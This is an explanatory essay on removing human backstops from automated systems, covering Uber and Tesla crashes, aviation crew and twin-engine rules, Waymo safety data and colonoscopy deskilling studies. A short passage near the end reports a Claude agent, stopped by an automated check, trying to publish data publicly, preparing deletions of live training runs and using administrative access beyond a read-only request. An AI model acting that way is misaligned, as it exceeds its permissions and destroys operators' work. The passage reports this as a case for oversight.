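Uber's earlier driving provided little evidence that one person was enough. Its test cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that Uber recorded in automated mode involved hitting a pedestrian. By the rule of three, 50,000 such trips can only establish that the chance of hitting one was below 6 in 100,000 per trip, or one every 187,000 miles, a distance some people drive in 15 years. Any trips before the autumn of 2017 also had a second employee aboard, so the car had more protection on those trips than it did with one person.

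The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Blaming the driver first is reasonable, since she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber had set up the car so that one person's lapse could kill somebody, and it hardly checked whether the driver was paying attention.

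When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A new camera system alerted them if the one behind the wheel looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber removed the one-second delay and let its software brake even when braking could only soften a collision. Uber and Volvo had considered their systems incompatible, but within nine months of the crash their engineers had moved Uber's radar to a different frequency so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

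### What a hand on the wheel can show

Five days after the Tempe crash, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work in Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered left into the paved triangle between the highway and an exit lane. The car accelerated to about 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The driver died of his injuries. His phone logs showed that a strategy game was active at the time.

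He had already told his family and a friend that Autopilot steered towards the barrier at that spot. The car's data showed two similar swerves in the previous month, apparently at the same place. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he corrected the steering within two seconds. Until that morning he had been a working backstop, so accident records would not have shown the problem.

The car monitored the driver's attention by sensing torque on the steering wheel. On a divided highway, at that speed and behind another vehicle, it would display the first warning only after he had gone three minutes without touching the wheel. At 70 mph, a car covers three and a half miles in that time. The NTSB found that the car had given him two visual warnings and an audible one earlier in the trip. It gave him none in the last 15 minutes, although he took his hands off the wheel several times for more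 than 10 seconds. The car sensed no torque for 43% of the final minute.

A shorter interval would have caught more of this, but torque is a poor measure of attention however often the car checks it. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone, and the car will register them as attentive. The sensor can also miss a hand that is on the wheel. In the IIHS study of Tesla drivers, about half of the warnings appeared while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, apparently because they weren't turning it enough. People learn to dismiss false warnings, as the Therac-25's operators learned to press "P".

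The car's emergency braking, which engineers had designed and tested to recognize vehicles, also did not activate. A crash cushion should have shielded the end of the barrier, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier and the state had not replaced it. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

### Watching the driver's eyes

In 2017, after the first of the two Florida crashes, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers find a better way to sense whether drivers were paying attention. The other five replied, but Tesla had not officially replied by 2020. The Drive's *NTSB slams Tesla for completely inadequate tech* reports that in 2018 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the company's rejection of eye tracking by calling the technology ineffective.

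A camera pointed at the driver's face can follow the head or eyes, so it comes much closer to measuring whether the driver is watching the road. It is also harder to satisfy with a quick nudge. But it can only establish where someone is looking, and the airline pilots whose minds wandered in Casner and colleagues' simulator study may well have been looking at their instruments.

The NTSB cites a study by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, in which drivers were more attentive when prompted after two seconds of disengagement than after seven. A shorter delay leaves less time for something to go wrong unseen, though it probably also produces more unnecessary warnings.

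Escalating warnings and lockouts give drivers a reason to respond. The IIHS researchers concluded from the Tesla study that escalating reminders were very effective at changing what drivers did, but the drivers learned to touch the wheel in time. The same sequence of warnings might work much better if drivers had to look at the road to stop it.

### The investigation and the 2023 recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarizes the agency's review of 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023. That total includes every crash initially alleged to have happened with Autopilot in use. The agency set many aside because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged, or the evidence was unclear.

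In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. These crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. For 109 of them, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least five seconds in 59 cases, and at least ten seconds in 19 of those. In 82% of the 135 crashes with suitable data, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

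NHTSA also found that the drivers had met Tesla's criteria for attention before they crashed, so the car's check had passed people who were not watching the road.

A review of crashes can show how drivers fail as a backstop, but it can't measure how often they miss hazards, because it leaves out every hazard they noticed in time. Avoiding something visible for ten seconds doesn't require fast reflexes, so these drivers probably weren't looking, or were looking without taking in what they saw.

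Another 111 crashes happened after the driver apparently turned off the automatic steering by accident, for instance by pushing the wheel too hard, while the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed but no longer followed the lane. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 the car crashed within five seconds. In the other Level 2 cars the agency tested, the automatic steering paused when the driver steered and then resumed on its own. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then turned off the automatic steering, which NHTSA thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving. The agency also criticized the name Autopilot for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

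On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of about 2 million cars, including every model it had made with Autopilot. The repair was a software update that, according to Teslarati, made the visual alerts more prominent and simplified turning the steering feature on and off. The update also added more checks, including when drivers used the feature away from controlled-access highways, and suspended use of the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

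Four months later, NHTSA opened a review of whether the update had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of the relevant kinds in updated cars, concerns raised by the agency's first tests, and the fact that drivers had to opt in to part of the repair and could easily reverse it. In one test, quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), the agency covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. That test does not show whether the update helped when the camera had a clear view.

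The 20 crashes are also hard to interpret. NHTSA counted 216 crashes in the same three categories in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month. Twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall would be between four and five a month. This large apparent drop is not a reliable measure of the update's effect, because the 20 included only the crashes the agency had found so far, and some cars probably did not have the update for the whole period. A fair test would compare crashes per mile on Autopilot before and after the update, with the same allowance for late reports.

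By January 2026, 98.8% of the recalled cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That percentage doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road. The agency has also been investigating Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system, which still requires supervision. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that in March 2026 NHTSA moved that investigation to the stage that typically precedes a recall and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles.

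### Whether partial automation reduces crashes

Tesla has long argued that Autopilot makes driving safer. In a statement reported by Fortune (2019), the company said that owners had driven billions of miles with Autopilot on and that, according to its quarterly safety reports, they were safer than people driving without assistance. If that is right, the safety benefit may outweigh the distraction found in the field studies, but the comparison has several weaknesses.

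Tesla learns of crashes mainly when an airbag or similar device fires. NHTSA says airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. Comparing Tesla's count with a national count of police-reported crashes could make its cars look more than five times safer for that reason alone. Tesla can also miss serious crashes if the car has no phone signal or the impact breaks its antenna, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that the cars had not reported to the company.

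Comparing Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas driven by hand avoids the first of these problems, but the two kinds of driving happen on different mixes of roads. Suppose drivers have one crash every 4 million miles on highways and one every million miles on other roads, and that Autopilot makes no difference on either. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on highways, cars using it will crash once every 3.1 million miles. If a third of the miles driven by hand are on highways, those cars will crash once every 1.3 million miles. Autopilot would seem more than twice as safe even though it prevented no crashes. A useful comparison would match the type of road, and preferably the traffic, weather, driver and age of the car.

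Insurers can compare claims for cars with and without a feature, so they do not have to rely on the manufacturer's crash reports. IIHS reported in 2020 that adaptive cruise control might have safety benefits beyond those of collision warnings and automatic braking. It found no similar benefit from adding automatic steering in field tests or insurance claims, but this does not show that automatic steering causes crashes. The systems and drivers' experience of them have changed since then, so these findings are weak evidence about the cars of 2026.

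A rough calculation shows why Pilot Assist could either increase or reduce crashes. In the first two weeks of the Volvo study, drivers in group C were distracted 15% of the time when driving by hand and 32% of the time when using Pilot Assist. Suppose that a distracted driver misses every hazard and an attentive one misses none. Pilot Assist would then have to deal with just over half of all hazards without the driver's help to keep the number of crashes the same. If it dealt with 90%, crashes would fall by almost four-fifths, even though the drivers were distracted about twice as often.

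Such a good crash rate would be the combined record of the car and its driver. A carmaker might relax the attention reminders because of it, and if drivers then stopped watching altogether, crashes in the same example would triple. To predict this, the carmaker would have to count the hazards that drivers had been catching, which a crash rate doesn't include.

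## 1981 to 2026: Backstops removed after their loss was measured

The Therac-25 and the 737 MAX are well documented because people died. When an industry removes a backstop and nothing goes wrong, nobody investigates, so a list of famous cases makes removal look more dangerous than it is. Aviation removed two major backstops, and both decisions have held up for decades. Airlines stopped carrying flight engineers, and regulators let twin-engine airliners fly hours from the nearest airport.

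### How the flight engineer left the cockpit

On many airliners of the 1960s and 1970s, a third crew member, the flight engineer, sat behind the pilots and managed the fuel, electrical and other systems from a separate panel. The engineer could also look out for traffic and catch the pilots' mistakes. Manufacturers gradually automated the engineer's panel work. When the FAA approved the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80 for a crew of two in August 1980, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a US pilots' union, objected. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, the government appointed a task force following an agreement that averted a pilots' walkout in March 1981.

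The task force had evidence that AECL lacked when it left the interlocks out of the Therac-25. Jets with two-person crews had carried US passengers since the mid-1960s, and by 1980 they made 42% of departures. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, could therefore examine aircraft already flying without the backstop. They compared accident rates on US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980.

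| Accidents | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from the Boeing 747, whose accidents were mainly turbulence injuries. Three-person crews did better in the last row, but they flew longer trips. Most accidents happen near airports, so accidents per departure is the fairer measure.

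The second row is the most relevant, but it is based on few accidents. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two people in the cockpit and 51 with three. The true rate for two-person crews could therefore have been anywhere from about half the rate for three-person crews to about 40% above it. The data rule out a large loss of safety, but the task force's conclusion that two-person crews were "at least as safe" is slightly stronger than the data support.

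Some evidence favored keeping the third crew member. In voluntary reports to a NASA database, two-person crews seemed to stray from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. In 37% of the near collisions that three-person crews reported noticing in time to avoid, the third person saw the other aircraft first. The task force gave these reports little weight because they were unverified and often omitted the crew size. It also cited an NTSB study of landing accidents, which found that the third crew member had warned the pilot on only 2 of 12 approaches, though a study of accidents excludes landings where a warning prevented one.

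Douglas had also tested its new aircraft, the DC-9-80. Its pilots and the FAA's flew typical airline routes with staged equipment failures, bad timing from air traffic control and a pilot pretending to be incapacitated. ALPA complained that these tests did not properly measure mental workload. The task force partly agreed, but it knew of no accepted method that would have done better. It rejected ALPA's proposal to test each new aircraft with both crew sizes because it thought differences in training, experience and personality would hide any effect of the third crew member.

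In July 1981 the task force found the DC-9-80 safe with two pilots, and judged that the forthcoming Boeing 757 and 767 could be as well. Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* recounts that United flew its 737s with three-person cockpit crews until 1981 and that Eastern Air Lines had agreed to keep a flight engineer on the 757. In *Aviation's Safeguard*, the pilots' union ALPA now defends keeping the second pilot by describing the two-person crew as a concept that was "rigorously tested and proven to be safe".

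### Twin-engine airliners far from an airport

If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails, the other is the backstop, and it has to run alone until the aircraft reaches an airport. US rules from 1953 kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport at single-engine speed, so airlines used aircraft with three or four engines on most ocean routes.

Jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines of the 1950s. Airlines wanted the limit relaxed, and the FAA relaxed it in stages under a programme called ETOPS, now short for "extended operations". The table lists the limits and conditions from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), which collected them in one rule.

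| Longest flight to an airport | First allowed | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's experience with the aircraft and engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977, in the Caribbean | No set rate | No minimum |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | About 0.05 | 12 months |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | A further 12 months at 120 minutes |
| 207 minutes | 2000, in the North Pacific | 0.02 | Existing approval for 180 minutes |
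| 240 minutes or more, on certain remote routes | 2007 | 0.01 | Existing approval for 180 minutes |

The FAA based these permissions on engine shutdowns, which are much more common than crashes and rarely hurt anyone. Each shutdown was a demand on the backstop, in the sense used for the Therac-20's fuses. The FAA normally required at least 250,000 engine-hours of service across the worldwide fleet of an aircraft type, and this requirement was still in its rules in September 2026. At the shutdown rate required for 180 minutes, that many hours would include five shutdowns, enough for a rough estimate, though at 95% confidence the true rate could still be more than twice as high. The year of flying at 120 minutes gave the FAA more data before it allowed 180.

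A simple calculation shows how the thresholds fit together. Let r be the chance that an engine shuts down in an hour, and D the hours needed to reach an airport. If the two engines fail independently, the chance per flight hour of losing one engine and then the other before landing is

2r × rD = 2r²D

This risk is 1 in 100 million at the shutdown-rate thresholds for 120-minute diversions and about 1 in 400 million at those for 180 minutes. The diversion is 50% longer, but the risk falls by about three-quarters because the lower shutdown rate applies to both engines. The FAA allowed the longer diversions only after engines had become less likely to shut down.

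But if one in 1,000 shutdowns had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the chance of losing both at the 180-minute threshold would be about 1 in 25 million per hour, roughly 17 times as high as if the engines failed independently.

A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines can cause both to fail. In *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), the FAA advises airlines to avoid doing the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit, such as changing both oil filters. If they can't avoid it, they should use different mechanics or have a second qualified person directly supervise the mechanic. Someone must then check that the work succeeded before the aircraft enters the remote part of its route, and some checks have to take place in flight. The FAA also encourages airlines to have different people add oil to each engine, because careless servicing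 had already led to shutdowns and diversions.

Running out of fuel can also stop every engine. In 1983 a twin-engine airliner landed without power in North America after taking on too little fuel. In 2001 another landed without power on an island in the eastern Atlantic because its crew had not realized that fuel was leaking. The FAA called both landings extremely lucky. A third engine would not have helped either aircraft, so the 2007 rule required a warning while there was still enough fuel to reach an airport.

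The FAA could also shorten an airline's permitted diversion or withdraw its approval altogether if it found a common cause of shutdowns or a systematic fault in the airline's programme. It could withdraw approval from an aircraft type too. Airlines had to report every unplanned shutdown within 96 hours, including those on ordinary short flights, and investigate if their 12-month average shutdown rate rose above a set limit. The FAA would not withdraw approval on the rate alone, because a single shutdown puts an airline with ten aircraft over a limit of 0.01 for a whole year.

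Twin-engine flights under these rules grew from under 1,000 a month in 1985 to over 1,000 a day in 2004, while engine shutdown rates fell by more than half. Before the programme began, the FAA considered 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours the best rate the industry could achieve. By 2007 the rate was 0.01 or lower, or about one shutdown in 6,200 eight-hour flights, according to Defense Daily. The FAA credits much of this improvement to its own requirements. Manufacturers would have improved their engines anyway, but under the requirements they had to correct the causes of shutdowns to keep valuable routes open.

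The FAA also made a large exception to measuring first. It created a way for the Boeing 777 to be approved without prior service, provided Boeing showed that it had removed the flaws found in earlier aircraft, passed demanding ground and flight tests, and ran a system for reporting and correcting problems. The FAA also let experienced airlines skip some or all of the waiting period, and it granted most later airline approvals that way. By then it had years of data on similar engines and on the airlines' maintenance, so this was less risky than it would have been in 1985.

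### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Manufacturers have since proposed going from two pilots to one during cruise. The other pilot would sleep, which could reduce the number of pilots on long flights. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reports that Airbus and Dassault presented the idea as an answer to pilot shortages and a way to give crews better rest. The lone pilot would have to meet higher standards of health and experience.

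The European regulator, EASA, commissioned a study of whether having one pilot at the controls while the other rests could be as safe as having two. Researchers led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre surveyed pilots, interviewed manufacturers and ran two experiments in realistic simulators. One used an Airbus A320 simulator to examine fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking, and the other used an A350 simulator to test normal flight and emergencies. The solo periods were designed to last 150 minutes, including time to wake and brief the resting pilot.

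Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) report in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that lone pilots rated their workload as comfortable, and that crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as they did normally. But the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the test shows how a groggy crew copes and provides little evidence about a pilot who faces a fire alone. Few pilots took part, so the experiment could also have missed a real difference.

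During a staged medical emergency, one pilot working alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the error only after the second pilot returned. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The trial procedure barred the returning pilot from making decisions for the first 15 minutes, and most participants had trouble following that rule.

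A second pilot also notices when the first falls ill, after about 90 seconds on average in one simulation. Existing sensors could not match this, especially when a pilot was only partly incapacitated. The researchers considered having cabin crew look in regularly, but half-hourly checks would take 15 minutes on average to find an unconscious pilot. A pilot flying alone also could not leave the seat, and healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks.

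Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two, which is a weaker finding than that solo flying is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so they could not assess how well those systems would work. They also expected no financial benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they saw no sign that this would happen.

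After the result, the pilots' associations said science now supported their concerns, in a statement carried by Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. ALPA's *New Aeromedical Study Raises Critical Safety Concerns Over Proposed Reduced Crew Operations* (2025) cited further medical research against the plan. In Aviation Week's *Pilots’ Unions Ramp Up Opposition To Reduced-Crew Studies*, the president of the European Cockpit Association had already complained that the project was not an attempt to make flying safer. Pilots have jobs at stake, as they did in 1981, but this time the regulator's own researchers agreed with them. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) expected Airbus to continue its research.

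*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. EASA now wants evidence that the new cockpit technology helps in ordinary two-pilot flights before anyone relies on it. Those flights would supply the missing measurement. An airline could run a device for detecting incapacitation while a second pilot is present and count the cases that the pilot notices and the device misses, without any passenger depending on the device.

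### Taxis without safety drivers

Waymo, a sister company of Google, made a measurement of this kind before it offered the public taxis without safety drivers in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), all Waymo employees, published the evidence in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. It came mainly from 6.1 million miles that the cars had driven in 2019 with a safety driver aboard.

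Waymo's cars had touched another vehicle, person or object 18 times. Waymo also simulated what the car would have done each time a safety driver took over, and found another 29 contacts. The accident record alone would therefore have included only 18 of the 47 contacts expected without safety drivers. Most of the 47 were minor. The 29 are estimates, since Waymo had to model how other people on the road would have reacted, but they indicate how many contacts the safety drivers prevented. Uber had no such estimate when it went from two employees per car to one before the Tempe crash.

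Once the safety drivers were gone, the cars' crashes could be compared directly with those of human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), also at Waymo, did this in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They used police-reported crashes on ordinary streets where Waymo operated, and adjusted for where its cars drove most. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death (95% confidence interval: 39% to 99%).

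Sceptics point out that the company wrote the study and chose the baseline. The human drivers include people who are drunk or driving old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder comparison. Police also miss many minor crashes, and researchers must estimate how many. A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re avoided some of these problems by using liability claims over 25.3 million miles. It found 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers, and 90% fewer than among people driving recent models with modern safety features. Claims cover only crashes for which someone holds the car responsible, but the two methods have different weaknesses and both show a large benefit.

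Neither study can establish much about deaths, because they are so rare. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how much driving would be needed in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Injuries were about 70 times as common, so fewer than 4 million miles without one would support the same claim about injuries.

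Waymo had driven 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel by September 2025. At the national death rate, human drivers would have a one-in-four chance of covering that distance without a death. That rate is a poor baseline for city taxis because it includes rural roads and motorways, where Waymo had done little of its driving. The large fall in serious injuries is better evidence that deaths would fall too, unless the cars have some rare fatal failure that human drivers don't.

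Cruise, owned by General Motors, shows why that condition matters. In 2023 Cruise reported that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. That October in San Francisco, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver would almost certainly have known she was there. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. Waymo also had to recall its software in December 2025 after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, a danger that crash statistics had not revealed.

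Tesla offered less evidence. When it began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. In January 2026 it started removing these monitors, beginning with a few cars while the rest of the fleet kept them, which was a sensible way to limit the damage from a mistake. But the crash rates Tesla published for its Full Self-Driving software came from customers' cars with a driver supervising, so they measured the software and the driver together. Tesla had also asked NHTSA to keep its descriptions of robotaxi crashes confidential, which left outsiders little to check. A count of the monitors' interventions, with an estimate of what would have happened without them, would have been much more informative.

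### When an extra backstop does harm

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued against adding protections without limit in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He was writing about proposals to post more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. An additional guard might stop a thief, but posting more guards also increases the chance that one of them is a thief.

More generally, Sagan argued that an extra protection makes a system more complex and can itself cause an accident. In 1966 part of the fuel in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit melted after a metal plate, added late in the design as a safety measure, came loose and blocked the coolant. People also leave work to each other when several are responsible for it. The 1981 task force similarly concluded that larger cockpit crews were harder to coordinate. And people may take more risks when they feel protected.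 Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA kept flying with damaged seals in its booster rockets partly because each joint had a second seal.

For decades US rules did not require airliners with three or four engines to carry enough fuel to reach an airport after losing cabin pressure, when they must descend and burn more. The extra engines had drawn attention away from emergencies like this, in which they don't help. Boeing studied a four-engine aircraft on a 16-hour route and found about five hours in the middle when, after losing pressure, it could have reached neither its destination nor its starting point. Airlines objected to a new fuel rule, arguing that 35 years of experience had shown it was unnecessary, but the FAA imposed it.

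Sagan's argument fits the earlier notation, with p for the primary system's failures and q for the backstop's misses. The backstop prevents p × (1 − q) harms per use. Let a be the harm it causes by its own faults, distractions and false alarms. It is worth keeping, leaving cost aside, only while

p × (1 − q) > a

As engineers improve the primary system, p falls but a may not, so a backstop that was once essential can become a net danger. Sagan described how a could be large but did not measure it. The Therac-20's interlocks in Chicago caused blown fuses and lost time, but no reported injuries. Anyone who wants to remove a protection because it might do harm needs an estimate of both sides of the inequality.

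### What the successful removals had in common

In the removals that have gone well, someone had evidence of how the primary system would perform without the backstop. The task force had millions of flights by two-person crews, the FAA had counts of engine shutdowns, and Waymo had simulations of what its cars would have done. The decision-makers also kept another protection against the most likely failures. An airliner without a flight engineer still has two pilots, and a twin-engine aircraft over the Pacific has a second engine, a planned diversion airport and enough fuel to reach it. Waymo's passengers have less backup protection, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence.

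It is less clear how much the gradual approach contributed. The FAA extended its limits in steps and could reverse them, but it approved the 777 without the usual service record, and that aircraft did well too. The flight engineer's removal did not depend on being reversible either, since an airline could not easily have brought the job back once manufacturers had designed cockpits without the third panel. Small steps make most sense when the early ones produce failures that people can count and survive, as they usually can with engine shutdowns. People would learn much less from small steps about a failure that happens once in a billion miles.

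These cases are also a biased sample, because they were included for having turned out well. Some companies have probably removed a backstop without measuring anything and been lucky, and nobody has counted them. Others may have measured carefully and still been wrong. To find out how much measurement helps, researchers would need to list removals when companies propose them, record the evidence offered for each, and follow them all for years.

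## 2024 to 2026: Human checks on AI systems that are usually right

Several writers have used engineering accidents to judge how well people can supervise AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Its cases are Tesla's Autopilot, Airbus and Boeing cockpits, and two American missile-defence systems. A person may miss a problem because the system gave no warning, or follow the system when it is wrong.

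The missile systems are the most useful comparison because the US Army and Navy used similar technology differently. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can both identify an approaching aircraft or missile and fire at it without human input. Army guidance made automatic firing the default for Patriot, and critics said Patriot training relied too much on rote drills. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units misidentified coalition aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. In some of that year's errors, the system was waiting for a human decision and an operator confirmed the wrong target.

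The Navy taught its sailors to doubt Aegis and make decisions themselves. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, under great stress, reported a descending military aircraft, although Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian one. The crew shot down the aircraft, an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people.

Kahn and colleagues concluded that keeping a "human in the loop", a person who must approve the system's actions or can override them, cannot prevent every accident. Their cases support this conclusion. But they chose cases in which accidents had happened, so they could not estimate how often operators miss errors. A handful of incidents also can't establish whether the Army or the Navy had the safer approach. They recommended qualification standards for users, consistent design and regular reviews of how organizations use these systems.

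*The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, a 2026 opinion article in Military Times, argues that a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is no safeguard, because attention and skill both fade. It cites the Therac-25 as the most famous precedent. But inattention was only part of the problem with the Therac-25. Its false dose readings could mislead even an alert operator, so a reviewer needs accurate information as well as attention.

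### A trained model and its overseers

In the AI case, the primary system is a model that its developer has trained to cooperate with people and avoid harm. The backstop is human oversight, in which people approve the model's actions, watch it work or review its output. A demand on the backstop occurs when the model does something harmful despite its training.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes training and oversight as separate protections. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) recommends training models to recognize their own uncertainty and ask for help, as a complement to outside safeguards such as limited permissions and human approval. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces an automated check on the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent (an agent is an AI system that can act for itself, for instance by running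 commands or sending messages). The announcement warns that the check does not eliminate risk and still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

It also describes three times the check stopped Claude inside the company. In one case, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, it tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and had prepared deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. In the third, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Training had not prevented any of these attempts, so the backstop was needed each time.

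### The Polish endoscopists

Some of the first measurements of how AI affects the people who work with it come from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

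*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI software in late 2021. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. As part of a randomized trial, the clinics switched the software on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after.

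Adenoma detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% of examinations. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. On days when doctors used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. Someone comparing only the days with and without the software would have concluded that it raised detection by about 3 points, even though detection with it was no better than before it was introduced.

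The clinics had also become much busier, with examinations rising from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), said the extra work could explain the decline. Budzyń and colleagues had also listed this problem. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The largest declines were at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, so part of the drop may have been a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

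If AI did cause the decline, three months seems too short for such experienced doctors to have lost much ability. A change in attention is more likely. The researchers suggest that doctors may become less motivated and less focused without the software, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI.

In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may simply move their effort to other parts of the job when a tool takes over one. They thought this would be unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. They proposed regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The Polish researchers replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses and that better trials would have to settle the matter.

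### Later studies of colonoscopy

Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

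| Doctors | Detection before AI | Detection with AI | Later detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while using AI on other days |
| 6 experienced, Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| 7 less experienced, Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

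Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI, which fits an explanation based on attention. But their study could have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Those doctors also found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden any harm from the AI.

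The Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues put AI in half of one center's examination rooms for three years and analysed 4,712 matched patients. As in Poland, the doctors were still using AI when the researchers measured their performance without it, because they worked in both kinds of room. Their unaided detection did not decline, but they may have improved for other reasons over the three years, and the study covered only one center. In *Reply to Henry and East*, their February 2026 response to critics, the researchers wrote that studies of the question differ too much to allow definite conclusions.

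Even a lasting loss of unaided skill might be worth accepting if doctors nearly always have the software and it helps them. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. At the hospitals that had the software, detection rose among doctors of every skill level.

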